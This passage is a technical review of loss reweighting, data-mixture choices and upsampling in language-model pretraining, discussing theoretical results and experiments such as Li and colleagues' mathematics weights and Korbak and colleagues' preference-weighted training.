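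When training data compete for a language model's capacity, what the model learns can change abruptly with the data mix. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on web text mixed with synthetic biographies, each containing five facts about an invented person. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of its training data, but about 80% of them when the share was 40%. Below the threshold, longer training barely helped. A 70-million-parameter model trained with a 20% share still scored near zero after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

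Gu and colleagues explain this as a knapsack problem. A model with limited capacity minimizes total loss by storing a fact only if that lowers the loss more than using the same capacity for web text would. The rarer a fact is in training, the less storing it lowers the loss. The frequency above which a fact is worth storing falls with model size, following a power law.

They varied the share of biographies, not the loss weights, but in the expected loss, giving data with share r a weight w has the same relative effect as changing its share to wr / (wr + 1 − r). For the larger model, a weight of about 1.6 would therefore be equivalent to raising the share of biographies from 30% to 40%. This suggests that a modest weight could make a large difference near a threshold and almost none far below it. Since large models can store only a small part of their training text, weights on contexts probably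 redirect some of their capacity, especially for rare facts.

### Weights that change the speed of learning

Even a model with enough capacity to fit everything learns some things faster than others. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li and colleagues point out that, under plain stochastic gradient descent, putting a weight wᵢ on text domain i is the same as changing that domain's learning rate from the shared rate η to η·wᵢ. The equivalence is only approximate for optimizers that transform the gradient nonlinearly, such as Adam.

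A simple calculation shows why this kind of influence is temporary. Suppose each training step removes 1% of the remaining error in some domain, and a weight of 3 raises this to 3%. After 100 steps, 37% of the error remains without the weight and 5% with it. After 1,000 steps, less than 0.01% remains either way.

Li and colleagues analyzed a two-domain version of this situation with linear regression. The inputs from the two domains lie in perpendicular directions, so a single set of parameters fits both perfectly. The weights therefore cannot change the best solution, but they do change the expected loss after a fixed number of steps (20 in the illustrated example).

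Adjusting the data mixture does not fully substitute for reweighting the loss. Li and colleagues proved that if each domain has its own best learning rate, any other mixture with a single shared rate leaves at least one domain with a higher loss. The mixture determines how many examples contribute to each domain's gradient, and so how noisy that gradient is.
Increasing a domain's weight instead scales up the gradient and its noise together, so a higher weight is not always better.

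A temporary advantage may be enough for a pretraining run. Developers fix the number of steps in advance and usually lower the learning rate toward zero by the end, so the run gives the model no later chance to learn what it has missed.

### A second way for weights to lose their effect

With enough capacity and enough training, weights on contexts lose their influence entirely, for a reason that has nothing to do with margins. Let w(x) be a weight that depends only on the context. The expected weighted loss is then

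Σ p(x) · w(x) · [entropy of p(·|x) + divergence of q(·|x) from p(·|x)],

summed over all contexts x. The model can change only the divergence. If it can represent every conditional distribution, it can bring the divergence to zero in every context at once. Each weight then multiplies zero, and the optimum is q = p whatever the weights are. The tilted-target formula gives the same answer, since a factor shared by every continuation cancels out.

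This is Shimodaira's correctly specified case, and Tian (2024) gives a similar short proof in *Lecture 3*. The true distribution has the lowest expected loss for each input, so it also has the lowest for any mix of inputs.

This argument applies directly to the population loss, so it could apply to a model that sees each example only once. It doesn't require any of the conditions behind the original vanishing effect, such as repeated passes over a fixed dataset, separable data or growing parameters. The training loss doesn't have to approach zero either, because the argument holds however large the entropy is.

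Real language models only approximate this ideal, and probably more closely on some text than on other text. A weight can do little to improve predictions that are already almost perfect, but where a large divergence from the true distribution remains, it can still affect how the model allocates its capacity and how fast it learns.

Suppose a developer gives all text about medicine a weight of 10. The model may learn medicine sooner and more accurately, but if medical writers in the corpus are overconfident, an ideal model will reproduce their overconfidence at the same rate as in the corpus. To make the model more cautious, the developer has to give cautious answers more weight than overconfident answers to the same questions.

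### What document weights change

Developers often give a whole document one weight, which applies to every token in it. This weight is partly a context weight and partly a continuation weight, because documents with different weights can start with the same words.

After a context x, the documents that continue with y have some average weight, E[w|x,y]. Putting this average into the tilted-target formula gives

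q(y|x) = p(y|x) · E[w|x,y] / E[w|x].

Reweighting makes a continuation more likely only if the average weight of the documents that contain it is higher than the average weight of all documents that share the context.

Now suppose that one type of document has weight w and all others have weight 1. Let a be the share of that type among documents that begin with x. The formula then becomes

q(y|x) = a′ · p(y|x, this type) + (1 − a′) · p(y|x, other types), where a′ = wa / (wa + 1 − a).

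Upweighting a type of document makes the model predict as if the document were more likely to be of that type, but doesn't change its predictions within each type. The table shows the effect of a weight of 10. The last column gives the factor by which the weight raises the probability of a token that occurs only in the upweighted type.

| Share of the type, given the text so far | Share after weighting | Increase for a token found only in that type |
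|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% | 9.2 times |
| 10% | 53% | 5.3 times |
| 50% | 91% | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 98.9% | 1.1 times |
| 99% | 99.9% | 1.01 times |

At the start of a document, before its type is clear, the weight makes the model about nine times as likely to begin the upweighted type of text. Once the type is obvious, the weight has almost no effect on what comes next. The main remaining difference is that the model becomes less likely to switch to text that is out of place.

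If a corpus contains transcripts of conversations with an AI assistant that always behaves well, giving them a weight of 10 makes the model more likely to produce such a transcript when it has no prompt. But the weight hardly changes the model's reply to a user, because the user's conversation is already formatted as a transcript, which makes the type of document obvious.

The result is different if the corpus also contains transcripts in the same format where the assistant behaves badly. The type of transcript is then no longer clear from the format, and may not be clear until the assistant replies. Upweighting the good transcripts raises the probability of good behavior at the point where the two types diverge. Once the first few words of the reply make the type clear, the weight doesn't affect the rest.

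These formulas describe a model that can represent every conditional distribution. A smaller or less thoroughly trained model could also become more accurate within the upweighted type, because it would devote more capacity to that type and learn it faster.

### Where gradient descent ends up

We cannot tell from the location of the minimum alone whether the weights have a lasting effect, because gradient descent may never reach it. Many tokens never follow a given context in the training data, so the loss is lowest when their probability there is zero. The softmax function, which turns a language model's scores into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero as long as the scores are finite. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss indefinitely by pushing the scores of unobserved tokens further down. This could in principle make the weights' effect fade, as growing margins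 do in classifiers.

Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, worked out what happens in a simplified language model. The training data contain a number of distinct contexts. Context j has frequency πⱼ, and token z follows it with frequency pⱼ(z). The model represents each context by a fixed vector hⱼ, and training adjusts only the matrix W that turns these vectors into token scores. The loss is

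L(W) = −Σ πⱼ · pⱼ(z) · log softmax_z(W·hⱼ),

summed over all contexts j and tokens z. Its lower limit is the entropy of the continuations in the training data.

The theorem makes two assumptions about the data. First, some matrix must reproduce the log-odds between the observed continuations of every context. Second, some matrix must give the observed continuations of each context equal scores and score them all above the unobserved tokens. Both assumptions hold if the vectors hⱼ are linearly independent and have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts.

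Under these conditions, gradient descent produces a matrix of the form

W(t) ≈ W* + R(t) · Ŵ.

The finite part, W*, matches the log-odds between observed continuations. The factor R(t) grows without limit. Ŵ is a max-margin solution, the smallest matrix that gives all observed continuations of a context the same score, at least 1 higher than the score of any unobserved token.

In the earlier example, "She ordered a cup of", the lead of "tea" over "coffee" settles at its best value of 0.69, but the lead of "tea" over a word that never comes next, such as "gravel", keeps growing.

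In a separable classifier, the growing term eventually dominates the bounded term, which depends on the loss weights. Here, the growing term gives all observed continuations of a context the same score, so only the bounded term can rank them. When every context has just one continuation, there is nothing to rank, and the theorem reduces to the ordinary max-margin result.

Thrampoulidis did not study example weights, but the theorem implies what they would do. A weighted loss has the same form as the unweighted one, with different frequencies in place of πⱼ and pⱼ(z), so the theorem applies to it directly. Three consequences follow by inference:

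- A weight on a whole context changes only πⱼ. This frequency appears in the loss but in neither W* nor Ŵ, so the weight has no effect on where training ends up.
- A weight on one continuation changes pⱼ(z), and therefore W*. With a weight of 3 on "cocoa", the probabilities of "tea", "coffee" and "cocoa" move from 60%, 30% and 10% to 50%, 25% and 25%, and they stay there.
- Positive weights never change which tokens follow which contexts, so they leave Ŵ unchanged.

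The lasting effect is certain only for contexts in the training data. In a new context, Ŵ may score two plausible tokens differently, even though it gives them equal scores in every training context where both occur. The growing term would then eventually outweigh the finite one, and the influence of the loss weights would fade there as it does in a classifier. This is also an inference from the theorem, and a reason to test upweighted behavior on prompts unlike those in the training data.

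### From the linear model to transformers

The theorem's assumptions are hard for a large language model to meet, because it represents contexts with vectors of perhaps several thousand dimensions, while its corpus contains billions of distinct contexts or more. Thrampoulidis notes that nonlinear layers could reduce the number of dimensions required. If the model still cannot match all the log-odds at once, it is misspecified, and weights on contexts again have some effect on the result.

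Thrampoulidis tested the prediction on synthetic data with 50 contexts, 60-dimensional vectors and a vocabulary of ten tokens. Over 10,000 steps, plain gradient descent, normalized gradient descent and Adam all moved toward the predicted solution, with Adam the fastest. Other analyses find that Adam can favor different separators, so this small experiment doesn't establish that the theorem holds for Adam in general.

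Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, let training choose the context vectors as well, instead of keeping them fixed. They studied the best solution under a penalty on parameter size as that penalty shrinks to zero, rather than following gradient descent directly. The scores again split into a finite part that reflects how often each token follows each context and a growing part that depends only on which tokens can follow. Contexts with the same possible next tokens end up with vectors pointing in the same direction, even if the frequencies differ.

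They checked this by training a four-layer transformer on simplified children's stories, with a vocabulary of 104 words and about 400 distinct contexts. They trained until the loss was within about 0.0001 of the entropy, and the geometry of the learned vectors resembled the prediction. So at this very small scale, a transformer can reach the state the theory describes.

Later work has focused on what the growing part represents. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) finds that linguistic concepts correspond to the main components of a matrix recording which words follow which contexts. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) still relies on the two results from 2024 to describe the implicit bias of next-token prediction. Neither result includes example weights, and both describe training in which the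 loss reaches the entropy of a fixed sample, which does not happen in large-scale pretraining.

Context length also matters, because nearly every long context in a corpus has just one ending. If a model fits each of these contexts individually, weighting that ending is the same as weighting the whole context, and the weight doesn't affect either limit. The tilt lasts only while the model treats similar contexts alike and has to divide its probability among their different endings.

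## What happened when researchers reweighted the pretraining loss?

Loss weights had a large effect in the best-controlled pretraining experiment. Li and colleagues doubled the loss weight on mathematics without changing the training data, and the model's score on mathematical word problems rose from 28% to 39%. In further runs with adaptive weights, the benefit was at least as large after 240 billion tokens as after 30 billion. Results varied in other studies, and in the one with the worst results, the weights were probably too weak to have much effect.

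### Loss weights and sampling weights

In most research on "domain weights" for pretraining, a domain's weight is its share of the training text, and the loss is unchanged. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) uses weights this way, as does DoReMi, the best-known method of this kind. DoReMi trains a small model, compares its loss on each domain with that of a reference model, and raises the share of the domains where the small model's loss exceeds the reference's by the most. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) uses "reweighting" both for methods that change the data mixture and for methods that change the loss, so a paper's title may not show which kind it tested.

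Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DataFlex*, built software that can adjust both sampling proportions and loss weights, but they tested loss weights only in instruction tuning. Their pretraining experiments compared only sampling proportions. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 30 billion tokens, DoReMi raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from 25.5% to 26.0%, and a similar method raised it to 25.6%. Guessing would score 25%, so these results provide little evidence about either method.

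Raising a domain's share of the training data shows the model more text from that domain and increases the domain's contribution to each update. Raising its loss weight only increases the contribution. *Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training* (2025) argues that developers should set sampling weights and loss weights separately, because loss weights determine what training minimizes, while sampling weights control how noisy the updates are. Its experiments cover only linear and logistic regression.

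*DomainPilot* (2026) points out that loss weights add almost no data-loading overhead because they affect only the loss computation, whereas changing the data mixture during a run can disrupt the data pipeline and leave processors idle.

### Doubling the weight on mathematics

Li and colleagues trained a model with about 1.6 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, of which 12.5% were mathematics and the rest web text. The mathematics consisted of problems with worked solutions. Only the solutions counted toward the loss, so mathematics made up about 10% of the tokens that the model was trained to predict.

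Every run with a given mixture used the same text in the same order. All weights were 1 for the first 20,000 of about 57,000 steps, while the learning rate warmed up. The mathematics weight then changed to its new value for the rest of the run. The table gives the final scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Muon and AdamW are established optimizers, and Li and colleagues introduced the ActGD optimizer in the same paper.

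| Weight on mathematics | Muon: MMLU | Muon: GSM8K | AdamW: MMLU | AdamW: GSM8K | ActGD: MMLU | ActGD: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.40 | 27.67 | 31.30 | 21.91 | 31.82 | 28.58 |
| 2 | 32.27 | 38.59 | 32.03 | 31.24 | 32.65 | 34.19 |
| 3 | 32.08 | 42.46 | 31.64 | 35.86 | 31.85 | 36.39 |
| 4 | 32.07 | 43.29 | 31.83 | 39.20 | 32.20 | 40.18 |
| 7 | 31.19 | 48.98 | 31.14 | 41.39 | 31.80 | 47.31 |

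GSM8K scores rose at every step, with every optimizer. Each cell is a single run, so the table doesn't show how much results vary between random seeds, but chance is unlikely to explain such a regular pattern. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so the difference between two scores has a sampling error of roughly 2 points. A weight of 2 raised scores by 6 to 11 points.

The effect on MMLU is less clear. A weight of 2 raised the score by 0.7 to 0.9 points, and a weight of 7 lowered it slightly. The sampling error of each score is about 0.4 points, so either change could be mostly noise, although the direction of each change was the same for all three optimizers.

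Validation loss measures the trade-off more precisely. In smaller models of 124 million to 774 million parameters, adaptive weights lowered the loss on held-out mathematics by 5.7% to 6.7% but made the models slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, raising the loss on held-out web text by 0.3% to 0.5%.

A mathematics problem is easy to recognize from its format, so this weight acts almost entirely on contexts. It can give mathematics more of the model's capacity or make the model learn it sooner. Faster learning probably explains much of the gain, because the unweighted model was still far from fully trained. Its GSM8K score with ActGD rose from 29% to 37% when Li and colleagues trained it on four times as much text.

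### More weight or more data

Li and colleagues also changed the mixture and left the weights equal. With Muon, increasing mathematics from an eighth to a quarter of the text gave scores of 32.16 on MMLU and 43.67 on GSM8K. The original mixture scored almost exactly the same when mathematics had a weight of 4. In this case, quadrupling the weight on 3.75 billion tokens of mathematics had about the same effect as doubling the number of those tokens.

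When mathematics made up half the text, the scores were 31.67 and 59.89. No weight on the other two mixtures reached that GSM8K score. Even a weight of 7 on the mixture with a quarter mathematics gave 30.89 and 58.23, worse on both tests. Modest weights improved on the original mixtures, but the largest gains in mathematics required more mathematics in the training text.

This pattern fits their proposition that no remix can match a well-reweighted model on both domains. The proof uses the fact that, in the simplified linear model, a domain's final loss at its best learning rate always falls as its share of each batch grows. Any other mixture must reduce one domain's share and so raise that domain's loss.

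The proposition does not show that reweighting is better than remixing overall, because the same reasoning implies that a mixture with more mathematics and a well-chosen learning rate can reach a lower loss on mathematics than any reweighting of the original mixture can. The simplified model also leaves out competition between domains. In a real language model, domains share parameters, so reweighting one can harm performance on another.

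### Comparison with training in stages

Developers often save specialized text for a late stage of pretraining. Li and colleagues compared this with reweighting on the same 26.25 billion tokens of web text and 3.75 billion tokens of mathematics, again using Muon.

| Training plan | Final MMLU | Final GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Web text, then mathematics | 29.45 | 36.62 |
| Mathematics, then web text | 31.78 | 0.76 |
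| Mixed throughout, equal weights | 31.40 | 27.67 |
| Mixed throughout, weight of 2 on mathematics | 32.27 | 38.59 |

The reweighted model's final scores were higher than the best that either staged run reached at any point (31.85 on MMLU and 37.91 on GSM8K). This result depends somewhat on the optimizer. With AdamW, the model that was trained on mathematics first ended with a slightly higher MMLU score than the reweighted model (32.28 against 32.03), though it too had lost almost all its ability to solve word problems.

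That loss suggests that efforts to shape a model early in training may not last. Under Muon, the model trained first on mathematics reached 18.5% on GSM8K, but subsequent training on web text reduced its score to below 1%. Some of the drop may reflect loss of the answer format rather than of arithmetic ability, because the test includes no worked examples.

### Weights that adapt during training

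Finding a good fixed weight requires a separate pretraining run for each candidate. Li and colleagues therefore proposed a rule called LARE, which sets the weights from the current loss on each domain:

wᵢ = ℓᵢ^(−1/2) / Σ πⱼ · ℓⱼ^(−1/2).

Here ℓᵢ is a running average of the loss on domain i, πⱼ is domain j's share of the tokens that count toward the loss, and the sum runs over all domains. The denominator keeps the average weight at 1, so the rule changes the balance between domains but not the overall scale of the loss.

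Li and colleagues derive the square root from an analysis of a classifier with noisy labels. Near the best solution, the typical size of the gradient noise grows with the square root of the loss. Weighting each domain by the inverse of that square root gives the domains noise of similar size, so a domain with a quarter of another's loss gets twice its weight. They present this analysis as motivation for the rule and don't claim that the relationship must hold for language models.

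In the 30-billion-token run with Muon, the mathematics weight settled at about 2.3 times the web-text weight and ended at 2.41 times. Because the rule uses a square root, the final ratio implies that the loss on mathematics was about one-sixth of the loss on web text. The model scored 32.24 on MMLU and 39.80 on GSM8K, close to the results with a fixed weight of 2.

The rule improved GSM8K scores by 5 to 12 points in all nine combinations of three optimizers and three mixtures. MMLU scores hardly changed when mathematics made up a quarter of the text and fell by 0.5 to 0.9 points when it made up half. The rule doesn't always find the best weight, since a fixed weight of 3 did better on both tests with AdamW.

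### Longer runs

If weights only made the model learn mathematics sooner, the unweighted model should eventually catch up. The results at 30, 120 and 240 billion tokens roughly test this. The paper's main results are hard to compare across budgets because the 30-billion-token experiments mostly used Muon with two domains, while the 240-billion-token run used ActGD and added code. But the appendix includes a matched 30-billion-token pair, which allows a comparison at all three budgets with the same optimizer and the same mixture of 87.5% web text, 6.25% mathematics and 6.25% code.

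| Training tokens | Share of steps with adaptive weights | GSM8K, equal weights | GSM8K, LARE | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 65% | 16.15 | 27.22 | 11.07 | 0.66 |
| 120 billion | 91% | 26.76 | 41.55 | 14.79 | 0.67 |
| 240 billion | 96% | 29.72 | 46.78 | 17.06 | 0.73 |

The gain did not shrink with longer training. Li and colleagues conclude that it grows, but the evidence for that is weaker. Percentage scores tend to change more easily near the middle of the scale than near the bottom, and on the log-odds scale, which allows for this, the gain is almost constant. The longer runs also used the new weights for a larger share of their steps, because the warmup lasted 20,000 steps in every run. Each score again comes from a single run.

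The unweighted model showed no sign of catching up, though. It gained only 3 points between 120 and 240 billion tokens, while the reweighted model gained 5. At 30 billion tokens, the reweighted model scored slightly higher than the unweighted model at 120 billion, which had been trained on four times as much mathematics.

The weights also raised scores on the other benchmarks. At 240 billion tokens, the score on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, rose from 15.8% to 24.8%. Scores on two coding tests rose from 17.7% to 24.4% on HumanEval and from 9.8% to 15.4% on MBPP. The MMLU score rose from 34.1% to 35.0%.

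These runs used about 150 tokens per parameter, which is long for such a small experiment but not by commercial standards. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens uses nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. A temporary advantage could still disappear before training reaches that ratio.

### How often the model saw each problem

The original vanishing effect needs many passes over a fixed dataset, and these models did not complete one. The appendix lists 17.2 billion tokens of mathematics, and no run used more than 15 billion. The longest run used 210 billion of 289 billion tokens of web text. The sources contained several solutions to some problems, because Li and colleagues removed only exact copies of question-answer pairs, but this is very different from showing a model the same solution hundreds of times.

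The model was not close to fitting the mathematics text either. If its loss on web text was about 2.5 nats per token, a loss one-sixth as large would be about 0.4 nats, well above zero. The experiment is therefore good evidence that weights work in single-pass training, but it doesn't show what happens when a small, valuable source is repeated many times during pretraining.

### Weighting text by a preference score

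In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested weighting closer to the kind that matters for a model's behavior. They wanted models to avoid toxic language, avoid revealing personal data and follow Python's standard style guide. They used automatic tools to score each sentence or line of the training text on the relevant property, then trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, using either ordinary training or one of five alternatives.

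Two of the alternatives weight the loss. Reward-weighted regression multiplies the loss on each sentence by exp(R/β), where R is the sentence's score and β controls how sharply the weights differ. Advantage-weighted regression first subtracts the model's predicted score at that point from R, so a sentence gets extra weight when it scores higher than predicted for its context.

Filtering discards the worst documents and repeats the rest to fill the same training budget. Conditional training keeps every document but puts a "good" or "bad" marker before almost every sentence, and users start the trained model's output with the "good" marker. The fifth method, unlikelihood training, lowers the probability of bad text.

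Conditional training did best overall. It reduced the average toxicity score of generated text about 13-fold, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It was also among the best methods on personal data, and only filtering produced fewer code style violations. The two weighting methods improved only slightly on ordinary training in all three tasks, and Korbak and colleagues found that these methods also reduced the models' general capabilities.

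This result may be weaker evidence against loss weights than it appears, because the training settings could explain it. Toxicity scores run from −1 (certainly toxic) to 0 (harmless), and reward-weighted regression used β = 1. The most toxic sentence therefore had a weight of exp(−1), or 0.37, compared with 1 for a harmless one. Even a model that matched the weighted distribution perfectly would produce the most toxic sentences only about 2.7 times less often.

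On the other two tasks, the weights in reward-weighted regression barely differed, so it was almost identical to ordinary training. The score for personal data is minus the number of detected items per character. A sentence with one item in 50 characters scores −0.02, and with β = 10 its weight is exp(−0.002), or 0.998. The code task used the same β and a similar score per character. Advantage-weighted regression used β = 0.1 on personal data, which made the weights differ more, but the same sentence would still get about 82% of the weight of a clean one in the same context.

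Apart from the weights, batch size is also a likely cause of the loss of capability. In the toxicity experiments, both weighting methods used batches of 1,024 and the other methods used batches of 64, so the weighting methods made one-sixteenth as many updates on the same amount of text. The table compares average scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, after further training on each task.

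| Method | Batch size, toxicity | GLUE, toxicity models | GLUE, personal-data models (all with batch size 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 64 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 64 | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 1,024 | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 1,024 | 58.2 | 70.1 |

A model with no pretraining scores 53.4, so the toxicity model trained with reward-weighted regression had learned very little. With the smaller batches, most or all of the deficit disappeared. The weights on personal data were also milder, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate batch size, but a 2.7-fold difference in weights seems unlikely to cause such a large deficit by itself.

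Korbak and colleagues searched over these settings and selected β by how well the model avoided bad text and how closely its predictions matched those of GPT-3, a much larger model. Sharper weights may have scored worse on the two measures combined. But filtering, an extreme form of weighting that gives the worst documents a weight of zero, was the best or second-best method at avoiding bad text in every task. On personal data and code, though, it moved the model furthest from GPT-3's predictions.

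Conditional training avoids that compromise. Reweighting changes the balance between good and bad continuations of the same text, so reducing bad text a hundredfold requires weights that differ a hundredfold. The marker instead gives good and bad sentences different contexts, so the model can learn both at full weight. The marker placed at the start of generation then selects which kind the model produces.

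### Weights based on loss and topic

Another group of studies uses weights to make training more efficient. *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training* (2023) scores each sample by its self-influence, a measure closely related to the size of its gradient. Early in training, it gives more weight to samples with high scores, because the model can learn the most from them. Later it gives them less, because a sample that still produces large gradients in a well-trained model is often noise.

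In *Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining*, Sow, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2025) updated each sample's weight throughout training based on its current loss. They compared several functions for turning a loss into a weight, including linear and quadratic ones, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. They report faster convergence and better performance, and the functions that gave less weight to redundant or uninformative text tended to work best.

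This seems to conflict with the rule of Li and colleagues, which gives the largest weight to the domain with the lowest loss, but their rule compares whole domains rather than single samples. A domain can have a low loss because its text is predictable, as worked solutions are, while the model still has a lot to learn from it. A single sample with an unusually low loss is more likely to be one the model already predicts well. Loss alone can't be used to distinguish text that a model has finished learning from text that was always easy to predict.

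The two-stage method in *ToReMi* (2025) adjusts each sample's weight during training based on the sample's topic and how learning is progressing. It aims to account for differences in quality within a domain, which a single weight per domain would miss. According to the paper's abstract, the reweighted versions consistently performed better.

*Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training* argues that weighting data is better than filtering it because filtering discards variety along with the bad text. Its method uses similarity-based quality signals to adjust each sample's learning rate during training, without changing the number of samples.

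### Rare behaviors, large models and later training

None of these experiments weighted anything very rare. The smallest domain in the work of Li and colleagues was 6.25% of the text, or about eight sequences in every batch of 128. At that batch size, a behavior that appears in one of every 100,000 sequences would turn up about once every 780 steps. A large weight would make those occasional updates much bigger instead of increasing a contribution to every update, and the mathematics results don't show whether a model learns well from that.

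The models were also small. The largest had 7 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 2 billion, while Beam has 501 billion. Larger models have more capacity to share between domains, so weighting contexts might have less effect on them. Li and colleagues saw no such decline between 124 million and 774 million parameters; the improvement in mathematics loss stayed at around 6%. But they gave the larger models proportionally more text, and the range is far too narrow to extrapolate to a frontier model.

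No one tested whether the effect survives later training, either. Li and colleagues kept their weights in place until the final step, so their scores measure the effect of weights that were still active. Korbak and colleagues trained their models further on GLUE, but to measure language understanding, not to check whether the models remained less toxic. A direct test would return all the weights to 1 partway through pretraining, or fine-tune the weighted and unweighted models on the same new data, and then measure how much of the difference remained.

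## Is repeating rare examples the same as giving them more weight?

Showing a model an example 100 times is equivalent to multiplying its loss by 100 only if every training step uses the whole dataset. Language models train on small batches, where the two methods differ. Repeating rare examples, or upsampling, teaches a model rare material faster and with less noise than reweighting does, but it can also mean training on the same text many times. The rare subset can then approach the conditions under which the effect of reweighting vanishes, even though the model sees the rest of its corpus only once.

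### Where the equivalence holds

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Upsample or Upweight?* that upsampling and upweighting are equivalent when every step uses the full dataset. They studied temperature sampling, a common way to balance languages with very different amounts of data. This method chooses each language with a probability proportional to n^(1/τ), where n is the number of examples in that language and τ is the temperature. At τ = 1, languages appear in proportion to their size, and higher temperatures make their shares more equal.

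If pᵢ is the natural share of language i and qᵢ is its share after upsampling, then a loss weight of

wᵢ = qᵢ / pᵢ

on the original data gives the same total loss, and so the same full-batch gradient. With minibatches, the two methods still give the same gradient on average, but individual batches vary around that average by different amounts.

### Gradient noise

Suppose a model learns to translate English into Czech, with 56 million sentence pairs, and Romanian, with 600,000. Romanian makes up 1.1% of the data, and a temperature of 5 raises its share to 29%. If each step uses one example, upsampling trains on a Romanian pair in about 29 of every 100 steps and leaves its gradient unchanged. Weighting trains on a Romanian pair about once every 94 steps and multiplies its gradient by 27.

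If the gradients in both languages are equally large before weighting, the mean squared gradient under weighting is Σ qᵢ²/pᵢ times that under upsampling, a factor that is never below 1. Because both methods have the same average gradient, a larger mean square implies a larger variance. The table applies the formula to the Czech and Romanian data.

| Temperature | Share of Romanian after upsampling | Equivalent weight on Romanian | Mean squared gradient, weighting relative to upsampling |
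|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 9.4% | 8.8 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 18% | 17 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 29% | 27 | 8.3 |

Li, Xu and colleagues trained a model on these two languages and confirmed that the gradient norm varied more between batches with weighting (a variance of 2.25) than with upsampling (0.62).

Their proof assumes that the gradients are equally large. At a temperature of 5, the ordering reverses if the Romanian gradients are less than about a sixth the size of the Czech ones. That could happen once the model has nearly memorized the Romanian data, but by then it has little left to learn with either method.

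Noise also limits the learning rate. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) analyzes a loss with two minima. The better minimum belongs to a group that should count for 60% of the loss but supplies only 10% of the data, so its examples need a weight of 6. Under the paper's stability conditions, stochastic gradient descent can stay near the better minimum at learning rates up to 2 with resampling, but only up to 1/3 with reweighting, because the weight of 6 lowers the limit by the same factor. In the paper's simulation at a learning rate of 0.5, the reweighted run soon moved to the worse minimum, while the resampled run stayed near the better one.

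The same problem may also occur in language-model pretraining. *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training* suggests that very uneven weights may have made training unstable in some of its runs.

The difference between repeating examples and upweighting them should matter less when every batch contains many examples of that kind, as when Li, Zhang and colleagues upweighted mathematics.

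### Faster learning, earlier overfitting

Li, Xu and colleagues also compared how quickly models learned Romanian alongside either Czech or French, which had 40 million pairs. Validation loss fell faster with upsampling than with loss weighting at every temperature they tried, and the advantage grew with the temperature. Both methods reached about the same loss given enough steps. All the runs used Adam, so the advantage is not limited to plain gradient descent.

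But at temperatures of 3 and 5, upsampling also caused the model to begin overfitting Romanian before it had finished learning French, so further training would have improved French at the expense of Romanian.

Their solution, Cooldown, uses a temperature of 5 for the first half of training and 1 for the second. They tested it on translation from English into several languages, with 76,000 to 1 million sentence pairs per language. The table gives average BLEU scores, which measure overlap with reference translations.

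| Sampling | Languages with the most data | Languages with the least data |
|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 28.3 | 30.4 |
| Temperature of 5 throughout | 26.6 | 32.4 |
| Cooldown | 28.1 | 32.4 |

Cooldown kept the full gain on the small languages and lost almost nothing on the large ones. It also worked in a language model trained on web text in four languages, where it lowered the validation loss on Swahili from 4.09 to 2.94 compared with sampling in natural proportions. The English loss rose only from 2.67 to 2.75. In a separate translation test, upsampling Romanian early gave better Romanian results than upsampling it late.

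### Why a weight of 100 is not 100 passes

A gradient describes the loss only near the current parameters, and it changes as the model learns. Karampatziakis and Langford (2010) pointed out in *Online Importance Weight Aware Updates* that multiplying a gradient by h is therefore different from taking h steps. In a linear model with squared loss, if one ordinary step removes 10% of the error on an example, about 0.003% remains after 100 such steps. A single step with a weight of 100 instead changes the prediction by ten times the error, so the model overshoots and ends up with an error nine times as large in the opposite direction.

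Karampatziakis and Langford derived a correction that calculates the result of taking a very large number of tiny steps. *Implicit Interpretation of Importance Weight Aware Updates* (2023) later gave this correction a firmer theoretical basis. However, the method is for linear models, and the pretraining experiments in the previous section multiplied the loss instead.

Weighting and repetition also differ in timing. An upweighted example that appears once produces one large update, which later updates on other text can undo. With 100 copies spread over the run, each update corrects only the error that remains when the model reaches that copy.

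The effect of repeating text also depends on how the repeats are spaced. Chai and Xiong compared models that saw the same tokens the same number of times in different orders. Replaying each portion of the data several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, raised held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

### What clipping does to a large weight

Many training runs limit the size of each step with gradient clipping, which scales down a batch's whole gradient if its norm exceeds a threshold, commonly 1.

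Suppose a batch contains 1,000 sequences, one of them rare. The other 999 together contribute a gradient of norm 0.5. Before weighting, the rare sequence contributes a perpendicular gradient of norm 0.02. If the rare sequence has weight w, the total norm is √(0.5² + (0.02w)²), and clipping changes the contributions as follows.

| Weight on the rare sequence | Total norm before clipping | Rare sequence after clipping | Other 999 after clipping | Effective weight |
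|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 100 | 2.06 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 49 |
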